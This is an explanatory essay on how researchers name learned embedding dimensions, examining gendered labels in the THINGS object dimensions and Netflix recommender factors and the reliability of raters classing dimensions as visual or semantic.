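# Human bias in naming learned dimensions: gendered and sensory labels

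## What is a learned dimension, and how does it get a name?

An embedding is a table that gives each item in a collection (an object, a word, a film) a list of numbers learned from data. Each column is a dimension, and each number in it is a weight, which measures how strongly the dimension applies to an item. The dimensions have no names, so to interpret one, people look at its top items, the ones with the highest weights, and write a word or phrase that seems to cover them. This word or phrase is the label, and a person who writes one is a rater.

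A dimension whose top items are a lion, a bear and a wolf is easy to label "animal". Many dimensions are harder to label, and some of the labels raters have chosen are gender stereotypes, which are widely shared beliefs that a trait, object or activity belongs with women or with men. For example, one dimension of everyday objects is labelled "feminine (stereotypical)". Raters also sort dimensions into broad kinds, such as "visual" and "semantic" (to do with meaning), and two raters do not always agree. Labelling bias is a systematic difference between what a dimension encodes and what raters say it encodes, caused by the raters or their procedure. The labels play no part in producing the numbers, so one has to know how the numbers are produced to see where bias could enter.

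### From choices to weights

Much of the work on naming uses dimensions from one experiment, the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three pictures and picks the object least like the other two, which leaves the most similar pair. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) ran the task with uncaptioned photographs of 1,854 everyday objects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The THINGS collection consists of these objects and their photographs, similarity judgements and brain recordings.

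Which two pictures go together depends on the third. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato shown with milk and a table goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead. Shown with a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. The participant never gives the reason. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe a later, larger round of the experiment in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They told workers to focus on the object and gave no hint about what makes something the odd one out. The median choice took under three seconds. The raw data therefore consist of triplets and the choice made for each, without any words explaining it.

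The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Zheng and colleagues had answers for 1.45 million of them, roughly 0.13%, and the 2023 collection has 4.70 million answers from 12,340 workers. Such a small sample is useful only if a few dimensions explain most choices, which the method assumes.

Each object $i$ gets a row of weights, $w_i$. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their rows: multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the products. The probability that a participant picks $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair, out of $i$, $j$ and $k$, is then

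$$P(i,j)=\frac{\exp(w_i\cdot w_j)}{\exp(w_i\cdot w_j)+\exp(w_i\cdot w_k)+\exp(w_j\cdot w_k)}$$

A dimension makes two objects more similar if both have high weights on it, and has no effect if either weight is zero. The computer starts with random numbers in 90 columns and adjusts them, over a thousand passes through the data, so that the probabilities fit the choices people made. Zheng and colleagues then removed the columns whose numbers had shrunk to almost zero, which left 49. The resulting table predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33.3%, and a perfect model would get only 67.3%, because people disagree.

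In an invented example with two dimensions, the necklace has weights (1.5, 1.0), the lipstick (1.6, 0.2) and the hammer (0, 1.8).

| Pair | Dot product | Probability | Dot product without dimension 1 | Probability without dimension 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| necklace–lipstick | 2.40 + 0.20 = 2.60 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| necklace–hammer | 0 + 1.80 = 1.80 | 0.29 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| lipstick–hammer | 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

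With both dimensions in place, the hammer is the likely odd one out. Without dimension 1, the lipstick is, since the necklace and the hammer still share dimension 2 (metal, perhaps). The fall from 0.64 to 0.14 measures how much dimension 1 matters to this choice. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) removed one dimension at a time across 10 million triplets and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. They did this both for people and for VGG-16, an image-classification network whose internal activity they had converted into odd-one-out choices.

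The top items on dimension 1 are the lipstick and the necklace, so a rater could name it "feminine". "Cosmetic" or "decorative" would more or less fit too. The two probabilities stay at 0.64 and 0.14 whichever name the rater picks, because the formula doesn't include the name.

### Why anyone can read the columns

The choice rule alone would not produce columns that people can name. Dot products depend only on the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, so rotating the whole table mixes its columns but leaves every predicted probability the same. Rotating the example by 45 degrees changes the necklace to (1.77, −0.35), the lipstick to (1.27, −0.99) and the hammer to (1.27, 1.27). The hammer now ties with the lipstick on the first column, and nobody would call that column feminine. Older techniques for simplifying similarity data, such as principal component analysis and multidimensional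 scaling, have a related problem. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) points out that their axes are often hard to interpret beyond the first few.

Zheng and colleagues added two restrictions. Weights cannot go below zero, and every unit of weight has a cost, so that the computer minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}}\log P(\text{chosen pair})+\lambda\sum_{i,d}w_{id}$$

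where $\lambda$ sets the cost and $w_{id}$ is the weight of object $i$ on dimension $d$. The cost pushes weights towards zero unless they earn their keep in predicting choices. This makes the table sparse: most objects have a weight near zero on most dimensions. The rotated table fails on both counts, since it contains negative numbers and the sizes of its weights add up to 6.93 where the original's add up to 6.10.

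Mahner and colleagues argue for sparsity because real objects tend to have only a few properties that matter, and for non-negativity because it stops dimensions from cancelling each other out. Non-negativity also makes dimensions easier to name. Two negative weights multiply to a positive number, so if the method allowed them, a single column could group one set of objects at its top and a different set at its bottom, and a rater would need a word for each end. Without negative weights, only one end needs a word, and the weight shows how much of that property an object has. The columns also become short enough to scan. In the 49-column table, the median object has a non-zero weight on 14 dimensions. Partly for this reason, researchers now also apply non-negative methods to AI vision models, as in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026).

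Still, the researchers designed the method to produce readable columns. In *VICE*, which introduces a successor to the method, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) describe the link between the two restrictions and interpretability as a hypothesis, and they call the older rule for deciding which columns to keep an arbitrary threshold. The penalty on weights also has a side effect. If two columns $a$ and $b$ are nearly identical, the single column $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ reproduces almost the same similarities with about 71% of the penalty, so the computer merges them. More data can separate such mixtures. When Hebart and colleagues went from 1.46 million to 4.70 million choices, the number of columns rose from 49 to 66, and some of the new ones were splits of old mixtures, such as "plant-related" and "green". A column that raters are inclined to call "feminine" might likewise combine jewellery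 and cosmetics, though one would have to check.

The columns also shift from run to run, because each run starts from random numbers. Zheng and colleagues fitted the model twelve times and got between 47 and 50 columns each time. Between any two runs, on average about 39 columns had a close match (a correlation of 0.8 or more) and around ten did not. For the 66-column table, Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times and kept the run whose columns recurred most reliably in the others. That is a sensible rule, but it means raters see only the columns from the chosen run.

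### From a column to a label

To name a dimension, researchers first sort the objects by their weight on it, from highest to lowest. The sorting requires no judgement, but choosing which objects to include does. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that the THINGS objects represent the nouns of American English and that this may leave some bias in the results. An object missing from the set can't appear among the top items, even if it would have corrected a rater's first impression.

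Then someone decides how much of the ranking to show, and practice varies a lot. Mahner and colleagues showed a grid of 30 images in five rows, with the highest-weighted images in the top row and the lower rows reaching down to the 32nd percentile. For *Core dimensions of human material perception*, observers saw images of materials running all the way from high weights to low ones. *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing* put the ten most extreme objects from one end of a dimension on one side of the screen and the ten from the other end opposite, and asked for labels that explained the difference. These are different questions. "What do a necklace and a lipstick have in common?" might get "accessories" for an answer. Put a hammer and a drill across from them, ask what separates the two groups, and "women's things" becomes a good deal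 more likely. (Why raters reach for a stereotype at all is a separate matter.)

Researchers choose who labels the dimensions and what instructions those people get. Martin Hebart, one of the paper's authors, labelled the 66 dimensions alone, inspecting each one by hand. He had also labelled the earlier 49, and those labels mostly agreed with the ones participants gave. Mahner and colleagues asked 12 people from the laboratory, aged 25 to 35, for up to five labels per dimension. Instructions can also narrow the answers. In the manipulable-objects study, participants knew in advance whether a dimension concerned vision, manipulation or function. The brain-imaging study *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* collected labels from 38 people, who were told to keep them short and concrete, name visible elements and complete the sentence "The images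 show…". These instructions favour labels like "necklaces" over labels like "femininity", regardless of what the dimension encodes.

Researchers then have to tidy the free answers. In the same brain-imaging study, they ran the German labels through Google Translate, turned singulars into plurals, and removed by hand the labels that seemed nonsensical or too generic. Changing "face" to "faces" is harmless, but removing "colorful images", their example of a generic label, may not be, since a dimension could well be about colour. The less the raters agree, the more room there is for such decisions. In the materials study, 20 observers produced about 40 labels per dimension, and the three most frequent labels covered 81% of responses on average, but only 15% for the least agreed-upon dimension.

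Finally, one label goes into the figure. Suppose that of twelve raters, five write "feminine", four "jewellery" and three "decorative". The printed label is "feminine", and readers can't tell that seven people wrote something else. Mahner and colleagues avoid some of this by printing word clouds of the six most frequent labels, but they did so only for the network's dimensions. They gave each human dimension the label of the earlier dimension it correlated with best, so those labels came from people looking at a different, though similar, column.

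### Prediction, description and representation

Papers in this area tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a dimension helps to predict behaviour, and the evidence for it is strong. In addition to measuring the 63.7% accuracy, Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 48 objects for which they had collected every possible triplet. They trained the model without any triplet that contained two or more of these objects. The model's predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones, and neither result depends on how the dimensions are labelled.

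Whether a label describes the dimension has to be checked against the rest of the column, since a word that fits the top items may fit little else. Mahner and colleagues found an animal-related dimension in VGG-16 that also gave high weights to cages and mesh. Agreement among raters only measures how consistently people answer, and people who have all seen the same few pictures can agree on the same wrong word. As a better check, Zheng and colleagues tried to reconstruct each of their 49 columns from 5,929 properties, such as "is red" or "made of metal", that other people had listed for the same objects in an earlier study. The median correlation was 0.58. They take this to mean that most dimensions can be predicted well, but it accounts for only about a third of the variance, even with thousands of properties, whereas a printed label offers one or two.

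Some tests that seem relevant to a dimension's label don't test the label itself. In *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, participants had to spot one low-weighted video among seven high-weighted ones. Success shows that people can see something the seven have in common, but doesn't show what that is. Participants supplied their labels only afterwards. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which first presented the 49 dimensions at length, reports a test with the same limitation. People rated objects along each dimension using example images, without seeing its label, and their ratings predicted how similar others would find those objects.

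The most ambitious claim is that the mind, or the model, represents the concept that the label names. Riesenhuber (2020) moves quickly to this claim in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on that paper, saying the study shows that people share a mental representation of objects built from a small number of meaningful dimensions. That could explain the choices, but the table pools thousands of people, and some evidence suggests that they differ. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the answers were about 86% consistent, compared with about 68% across different people. The repeats came only 16 to 20 trials apart, so memory may have inflated the first number, but the gap is wide enough that the pooled table may not describe any one participant very well.

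Brain recordings can provide evidence for the columns beyond the odd-one-out task. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* takes the 66 columns as "core object dimensions" and maps them onto brain activity recorded while people looked at objects. If a column predicts activity in some region, that supports the column but not yet its name, because the analysis uses only the weights. Renaming "feminine" as "decorative" would not change the brain map.

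## Which learned dimensions have been given gendered names?

Two of the 66 dimensions of THINGS objects have names that refer to gender: "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)". A well-known example from film recommendation is an axis running from films for women to films for men, which researchers made up to explain a method. Long before either, a psychologist named a dimension of national cultures "masculinity". The people who chose these names had very different grounds for choosing them.

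### The 66 names

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, print the whole list, which they use to train language models that take in pictures as well as text. They number the dimensions from 0, so that "feminine" is number 28 and "masculine" number 64. Sorted by subject instead, the names are these, though several would fit in more than one row:

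| Subject | Names |
|---|---|
| Gender | feminine (stereotypical); masculine (stereotypical) |
| People and bodies | body-related or people-related; head-related; body part-related; foot-related or walking-related; child-related or cute; seeing-related, small, or round |
| Work, machines and danger | tools or elongated; construction-related or craftsman-related; weapon-related or danger-related; farm-related or historical; medicine-related; measurement-related or numbers-related; electronics or technology; transportation-related or movement-related |
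| Home and leisure | household; house-related or furnishing-related; bathroom-related or wetness-related; seating-related, standing-related, or lying-related; box-related or container; colorful or playful; music-related, hearing-related, or hobby-related; sports-related or playing-related |
| Food and nature | food-related; dessert-related; fluid-related or drink-related; plant-related; animal-related; water-related; outdoors; flying-related or sky-related; heat-related or light-related; coldness-related or winter-related |
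| Worth and disgust | valuable or precious; disgusting or slimy |
| Colour | red; orange; yellow; green; white; black; sand-colored |
| Material and texture | textile; metallic or artificial; wood-related or brown; paper-related or flat; string-related or stringy; fluffy or soft; decay-related or grainy |
| Shape and pattern | circular or round; spherical or voluminous; elliptical or curved; tubular; stick-shaped or cylindrical; cylindrical, conical, or cushioning; upright, elongated, or voluminous; long or thin; thin or flat; pointed or spiky; repetitive or spiky; oriented or many things; coarse pattern or many things; fine-grained pattern; grid-related or grating-related; beams-related or mesh-related |

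The table also has a masculine column, which is separate from the feminine one rather than its opposite end. No column has negative values, so an object can have weight in both gendered columns or in neither, and a hammer with no weight on "feminine" isn't masculine for that reason.

The masculine column also seems to have a low total weight. Hebart and colleagues sorted their dimensions by total weight, from most to least. If E and colleagues kept that order, "feminine" ranks 29th of 66 and "masculine" 65th, ahead of only "fine-grained pattern". A low total can mean that few objects have much weight on the column, or that many have a little. Either way, the person naming it probably had fewer strong examples to look at than for "food-related", which ranks second.

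Martin Hebart, who labelled all 66 columns, did not write "masculine" beside the tools, weapons or construction columns, or "feminine" beside "household", "textile" or "child-related or cute". A labeller who saw gender everywhere could have done both, so it would be hasty to accuse Hebart of that.

The neighbouring columns also limit what the two gendered columns can contain. The penalty on weights pushes near-identical columns to merge, so "masculine" can't just repeat the tools column, and "feminine" can't copy "valuable or precious", where one might expect to find the jewellery. Each must capture some pattern in people's choices that the other columns don't fully cover, though this doesn't settle what the pattern is.

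Of the 66 names in the list, 44 give at least two alternatives, but none of the gendered names do. In "tools or elongated", for example, the rater evidently couldn't or didn't want to choose between what the objects are for and how they look. "Feminine or decorative" would have followed the usual pattern and made it clear to readers that the column might be about decoration. In "feminine (stereotypical)", the second word qualifies the first instead of giving an alternative.

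### What stood behind the two words

Hebart's earlier 49 labels mostly matched the participants', which is some reassurance about his judgement in general but much weaker support for "feminine (stereotypical)". Hebart and colleagues describe no round of naming by participants for the 66 columns, and the earlier labels that didn't match could be the very ones most open to stereotyping. The commentary *How the mind sees the world* reports that participants named most of the 49 easily and very consistently, but its examples are "food-related" and "red", and agreement on "red" is unsurprising.

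Some of the wording also changed between the 49 dimensions and the 66. In *What is memorable across the Pacific Ocean shows evidence of prior learning*, Chen, Wang and Woodman (2025) used the older set to study which objects Chinese and American participants remember. They quote two of its labels in full: "made of metal/artificial/hard" and "construction-related/physical work-related". The closest names in the list of 66 are "metallic or artificial" and "construction-related or craftsman-related", so the gendered word "craftsman" has replaced "physical work". The two construction dimensions are not identical, and the word may have changed when E and colleagues copied the list, but nothing suggests that the objects became more male.

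Chen and colleagues then had a language model, DeepSeek R1, shorten the 49 labels to pairs of words, using only the labels themselves. The construction label became "Construction/work", which dropped the reference to a craftsman. Two words leave little room for a qualifier, so a label like "feminine (stereotypical)" could easily lose "stereotypical" when shortened this way.

Zheng and colleagues had given readers more evidence for judging a column's name than E and colleagues did, whose table prints the 66 names without any objects. For each column, Zheng and colleagues showed the four objects with the highest weights and the twelve properties that did most to predict the column, with a bar for the size of each contribution. The people who listed those properties had never seen the column, so "feminine" would have some independent support if "worn by women" topped the list, whereas "shiny"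 and "small" at the top would suggest a different name.

The workers who made the choices could report their gender after every 20 triplets. The final dataset includes 6,619 women, 4,400 men and 56 people who gave another answer, so about 60% of those who answered were women. Women's share of the choices may differ, because workers could do as many rounds as they liked. The model never used this information, and Hebart and colleagues leave differences between men's and women's similarity judgements for others to study.

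The pictures did introduce some gender information, though. The objects in THINGS include "boy" and a corset, which E and colleagues describe in a caption as a garment worn by women. A worker who pairs a corset with another item of women's clothing may simply know who wears them, without relying on a stereotype.

### What the bracket does

"(Stereotypical)" may mean that a shared belief that certain objects go with women guided the workers' choices, or Hebart may be signaling that he does not endorse the association himself.

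The report is a claim about thousands of workers, and their choices alone can't establish it, because someone who pairs a lipstick with a necklace as women's things gives the same answer as someone who pairs them as small, shiny things. The disclaimer is not about the workers, so no data could count against it.

The list gives some reason to read the bracket as a disclaimer. If it marked shared opinions, "disgusting or slimy", "valuable or precious" and "child-related or cute" would need one too, since what counts as disgusting or cute is also a matter of opinion. Only the gendered names have one, which suggests that the bracket is there because gender is a sensitive subject. Hebart may well have meant both, but then a reader can't tell how much he was claiming.

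E and colleagues treat the label as a report of what the dimensions encode. They mention the "emergent stereotypical gender dimensions" as an example of how dimensions learned from behaviour can encode social norms or biases. They could be right, but the choices produced a column of weights, and the person who looked at it supplied the word "stereotypical".

People plausibly share beliefs about the gender of objects. *Qualities underlying the definitions of gender* reports three studies that began with items children had assigned to males or females. Some were traditional stereotypes, like a hammer and an iron, and others had a more metaphorical connection to gender, like bears and flowers. When undergraduates rated the items on 40 common adjectives, the ratings produced three factors, two related to the masculine items and one to the feminine ones. Masculine and feminine did not form a single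 scale, even though the studies began with gendered items.

This makes the one-word qualifier "stereotypical" look rather crude. People may associate a corset with women because women wear it, an iron because women traditionally did the ironing, and flowers because of a metaphor. "Stereotypical" is a stretch for the corset. Which of these associations matters for the THINGS column depends on the objects in it, and the qualifier doesn't show which one applies.

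But this evidence concerns the dimension's name. The children in those studies sorted objects by gender because they were asked to, while the THINGS workers only picked the odd one out.

### Films for men, films for women

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain a method for predicting how a customer will rate a film. Each film gets a list of numbers, and so does each customer. They call the columns factors, which are dimensions under another name. The predicted rating of film $i$ by customer $u$ is

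$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_i+b_u+q_i^\top p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating of all films, $b_i$ is how far this film usually lands above or below it, and $b_u$ is how generous this customer tends to be. In their example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and a critical customer called Joe gives 0.3 less than the average customer, which makes 3.9. The last term is the dot product of the film's numbers $q_i$ and the customer's numbers $p_u$, and it adjusts the prediction for taste. Unlike the object weights, these numbers can be negative, so every column has two ends to name.

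Koren and colleagues illustrate the idea with a plot that has two axes, one for films aimed at women versus films aimed at men and one for serious versus escapist films. They place famous films and a few fictitious customers on it. One customer, Gus, should love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and find *Braveheart* about average. The paper calls the female-versus-male axis hypothetical. Koren and colleagues chose its name first and then put the films where they seemed to belong. The plot explains the method well, but it isn't evidence that real ratings contain a gender dimension.

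The axis's label is slightly less precise in the caption than in the text. In the text, it is "female- versus male-oriented", a description of films. In the caption, it is "male versus female" and applies to customers as well. But a customer's position on the axis only measures taste, so a woman who shared Gus's opinions would have the same position as Gus.

In the same article, Koren and colleagues also plot the first two factors they learned from data, using more than 100 million ratings released by Netflix. About 500,000 anonymous customers had rated more than 17,000 films on a scale of one to five stars. At one end of the first factor they find lowbrow comedies and horror films "aimed at a male or adolescent audience", such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*. At the other end are dramas, and comedies with serious undertones, that have strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*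 and *Moonstruck*. The second factor runs from quirky independent films to mainstream, formulaic ones.

I don't think this description shows that the hypothetical axis turned up in real data. One end is described by its audience and the other by its characters, and a film with a strong female lead can have plenty of male fans. "Male or adolescent" also leaves open whether the relevant difference is sex or age. The two ends differ in seriousness too, which was a separate axis in the invented plot. Koren and colleagues remark that someone familiar with the films can see clear meaning in the factors, which is surely true, but such a person already knows who these films are supposed to be for.

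The direction of the axis is less secure than it looks, too. To find the numbers, the method minimises

$$\sum_{(u,i)}\left(r_{ui}-\mu-b_i-b_u-q_i^\top p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2+b_i^2+b_u^2\right)$$

where the sum runs over the known ratings $r_{ui}$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large numbers. Rotating the films and the customers together doesn't change this total, because the penalty uses only squared lengths. The two restrictions that rule out most such rotations in the object table don't apply here. Koren and colleagues pick out the most important dimensions first, which is a reasonable way to choose axes. It doesn't guarantee that each one matches a single idea.

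In their plot, *Kill Bill* and *Natural Born Killers* sit in the top left corner, where lowbrow meets independent, and *The Sound of Music* sits in the bottom right. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees makes one axis run roughly from *Kill Bill* to *The Sound of Music*. Rotating the customers' positions the same way leaves every predicted rating unchanged. A rater might then call that axis "violent versus wholesome" without thinking of women or men.

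The ratings alone can't show who the audience was, because the customers were anonymous. Koren and colleagues explain how to include a customer's gender or age group where a company knows it. Each such attribute gets its own list of numbers, which the model adds to the customer's list. One could then check whether being a man moves a customer towards *Half Baked*. For the Netflix plot, the male audience is an inference from the films. "Aimed at" is also a claim about what film-makers intended, which ratings couldn't reveal even if every customer had stated their gender.

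### An older "masculinity"

Gendered names for learned dimensions are older than machine learning. Around 1970 the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries, partly with factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few dimensions behind many related answers. One dimension separated countries where employees cared more about earnings and advancement from countries where they cared more about cooperation and a good relationship with their manager. Hofstede named it "masculinity" because men in the survey tended towards the first set of goals and women towards the second. Critics objected that the name presents ambition as male and care as female. Hofstede defended it, and a 1998 book on the subject is subtitled "The Taboo Dimension of National Cultures". The consultancy that carries on the work now calls the dimension "Motivation towards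 Achievement and Success", though the new name doesn't by itself change any country's score.

| Dimension | Who chose the words | What they went on | Gender in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feminine" and "masculine" objects | Martin Hebart | Inspection of the columns | Workers could report it, but the model didn't use it |
| Female-versus-male film axis | Koren and colleagues | Nothing learned, since they invented the axis | No, the customers are fictitious |
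| First Netflix factor | Koren and colleagues, who describe its ends without naming it | The films at each end | No, the customers are anonymous |
| "Masculinity" of national cultures | Geert Hofstede | Work goals, and how men's and women's answers differed | Yes |

Hofstede had the best evidence of the three because he could point to a difference between men and women. That didn't settle the argument, since one can accept that men at IBM cared more about promotion around 1970 without agreeing that ambition should be called "masculinity".

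Viewers' gender bears directly on a claim that a film has a male audience. Even knowing every worker's gender would help less with the THINGS columns, because men and women can share a gender stereotype about objects. If both relied equally on the "feminine" column, they might share that stereotype, or they might all have been thinking about jewellery.

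## How do raters decide that a dimension is visual, tactile or conceptual?

The top items on a dimension often share several properties, so more than one label can fit. This is true even of dimensions called "visual", a label that seems safer than "feminine" because people can usually see whether ten objects have the same colour. Suppose the top items are a barrel, a crate, a log and a rolling pin. All four are brown, have a visible grain, feel hard and slightly rough, and are made of wood. A rater could correctly write "brown", "rough" or "wooden" for all four, but "brown" describes how they look, "rough" describes how they would feel, and "wooden" depends on knowing what they are.

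Hebart's list of 66 names includes "wood-related or brown", which leaves open whether the dimension encodes colour, material or both. Objects with only one of the two properties could settle this. If the dimension encodes colour, a brown leather suitcase should have a high weight and a white-painted wooden chair a low one. If it encodes material, the order should reverse. If it combines the two, both objects will probably have middling weights, so a rater who sees only the top items won't see them.

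Researchers often also want to count how many of a model's dimensions concern appearance and how many concern meaning. A rater then has to decide whether a dimension labelled "wood-related or brown" is visual, semantic or mixed, and the conclusion about the model depends on the totals.

### Two experts and 138 dimensions

Mahner and colleagues collected names and classifications separately. Twelve laboratory participants named the 70 dimensions of the image classifier VGG-16. For the comparison between people and networks, two experts from the laboratory looked at the top images of each dimension and classed it as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture, or unclear. They also judged whether it reflected one concept, several, or nothing interpretable. They didn't know whether a dimension came from people or from a network. They agreed 81.86% of the time on the first question and 90% on the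 second, and a third rater, also from the laboratory, settled the disagreements.

Most of the human dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed dimensions. Similar shares were rated unclear, with 5 of 68 human dimensions (7.35%) and 6 of 70 network dimensions (8.57%). Mahner and colleagues conclude from these ratings that people judge similarity mainly by meaning, while networks lean towards appearance.

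Mahner and colleagues also used these ratings in a much larger analysis. For each of 10 million triplets, they found the dimension that mattered most to the choice and looked up its category. Semantic dimensions were even more dominant in people's choices than in the table. The 10 million triplets don't make the classification any more certain, though, because the categories all come from the same 138 ratings.

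There is decent evidence that the experts were responding to real properties of the dimensions rather than rating them arbitrarily. Mahner and colleagues also had raters classify dimensions from earlier layers of VGG-16, and the visual share was largest in the earliest ones, as expected of layers that respond to features such as edges and colours. Four other networks also showed the visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learns to match images with text.

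Careless mistakes are unlikely to have created a false difference between people and networks either. The experts didn't know which source a dimension came from, so random errors would tend to make the two look more alike. A false difference would require a rating habit that affects the two sets of dimensions unequally, and blinding can't rule that out. For example, the experts found the networks' dimensions harder to interpret. A rater who sees cages and mesh in a grid of animals may fall back on pattern or texture, and the "visual" rating would then partly measure how mixed the dimension's images are.

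The pictures also differed, with one photograph per object in the human table and 13 in the network's, which has 24,102 in all. A network dimension can therefore separate a red car from a blue car, while a human dimension has a single weight for "car". This gives the network more room for purely visual dimensions. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since Hebart had named the earlier human dimensions and colleagues in the laboratory could have recognised some of them.

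The workers' instruction to focus on the object probably isn't what made the human dimensions look semantic. Mahner and colleagues tested whether it steered people towards meaning by giving 300 triplets to two separate groups, one with the usual instruction and one told to focus on the whole image. After exclusions, 622 people remained. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.872, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.874 that the researchers estimated as the ceiling for the object group.

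### How good is 81.86%?

Two raters who barely looked at the pictures would still agree fairly often if both said "semantic" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

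To get $p_e$, one needs to know how often each rater used each category. Suppose both experts called 60% of dimensions semantic, 20% visual, 12% mixed and 8% unclear. These shares are invented. Two people handing out the categories at random in these proportions would both say "semantic" on 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of dimensions. Adding the other three categories gives

$$p_e=0.60^2+0.20^2+0.12^2+0.08^2=0.4208$$

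and kappa is (0.8186 − 0.4208) / (1 − 0.4208), or about 0.69. The experts would have covered a little over two thirds of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Other invented shares give quite different values for the same 81.86%:

| Semantic | Visual | Mixed | Unclear | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
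| 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The human table is more lopsided, so equal raw agreement on the two sets of dimensions would mean a lower kappa for the human set.

If the experts disagreed at the overall rate on the 138 human and VGG-16 dimensions, about 25 of them went to the third rater. The extra vote gives each dimension a category but doesn't make it less ambiguous. The effect of a dispute also depends on which categories the experts chose. If one says "visual" and the other says "mixed", either answer still fits the claim that networks favour appearance. A dispute between "visual" and "semantic" could move a dimension from one side of the comparison to the other. A single percentage, with or without the correction, doesn't distinguish these cases.

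### The check with a text embedding

To address possible rater bias, Mahner and colleagues took an existing embedding that gives each noun 300 numbers learned from text alone, and used the numbers for the 1,854 object names to predict the objects' weights on each dimension. They reasoned that text should predict a semantic dimension well and a visual one badly. If the experts' categories were arbitrary, they would be unrelated to how well text predicted each dimension.

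The experts' categories were closely related to how much of a dimension's variance the text embedding explained. Calling a dimension semantic whenever the embedding explained more than a set share of its variance reproduced the experts' categories with up to 90% balanced accuracy for the human dimensions. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two categories, so guessing gets 50%.) The best cut-off lay between 20% and 30% of variance for every model. The 90% figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the most favourable cut-off, but it is far above guessing.

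So "visual" and "semantic" correspond to a measurable difference between dimensions. The check on whether people have more semantic dimensions than networks is much weaker. To remove ambiguity, Mahner and colleagues left out every dimension that the raters had called mixed or unclear. But mixed dimensions make up a large part of the reported difference between people and networks, and a rater's habits would matter most in judging them.

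Their accounts of the outcome are also hard to reconcile. In the main text, they say the text embedding showed a similar pattern of visual bias. In the supplement, they report "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks", which sounds like no difference. In a caption there, they say that the raters have a systematic visual bias, but that it applies equally to people and networks. Perhaps text predicts the clear-cut dimensions of people and networks about equally well, and the two differ in how many dimensions of each kind they have. That would fit the headline result, but the main evidence for that result would then be the raters' counts.

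A more basic limitation is that text contains plenty of information about appearance, because objects with related names often look alike. An embedding that puts "lettuce", "spinach" and "cabbage" close together will predict a "green" dimension reasonably well even if the dimension encodes only colour. Raters may also mistake colour for category if they recognise three vegetables before they notice that all three are green. The text embedding and the raters would then agree on the wrong interpretation.

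### Strangers sorting 1,059 dimensions

Mahner and Hebart returned to the question with other colleagues in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which covers 162 vision models with 50 dimensions each. They grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and picked one representative dimension from each. People recruited online saw the 64 images that scored highest on a representative dimension, with at most one per type of object, and labeled the dimension "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". Of the 570 participants, 432 passed an attention check, which left about six ratings per dimension.

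The instructions define "visual" as a shared colour, texture or shape "without a clear shared concept". A grid of green plants therefore can't be labelled "visual", though it can be labelled "both". The researchers also included a grid of dogs to catch people who weren't trying. It was the easiest grid in the experiment, but they sensibly accepted either "semantic" or "both", since dogs are a category and also look like one another.

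On average, raters chose the majority label on 65% of trials. When the researchers split the raters of a dimension into two halves, the halves arrived at the same majority label in 57% of splits for the median dimension. The 65% may be somewhat generous, because with six raters each person's own vote helps to decide the majority, unless the researchers left it out. Reliability varied a great deal between categories:

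| Majority label | Raters who chose it, on average | Splits in which both halves chose the same label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 77% |
| Visual | about 63% | 49% |
| Semantic | about 63% | 43% |
| Both | 57% | 35% |

Raters were most consistent when they saw no pattern. When the majority said "both", the other raters mostly said "semantic" (44%) or "visual" (42%). When the majority said "visual", the most common alternative was "neither" (43%).

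The researchers reasonably take these structured disagreements as support for the majority labels, since raters who answer "semantic" or "visual" for a mixed dimension have each noticed one of its two aspects. But a median of 35% means that the label "both" often depends on which raters are asked. The confusion between "visual" and "neither" also makes the earlier worry about untidy dimensions more plausible, because it suggests that people find it hard to tell a subtle visual pattern from no pattern.

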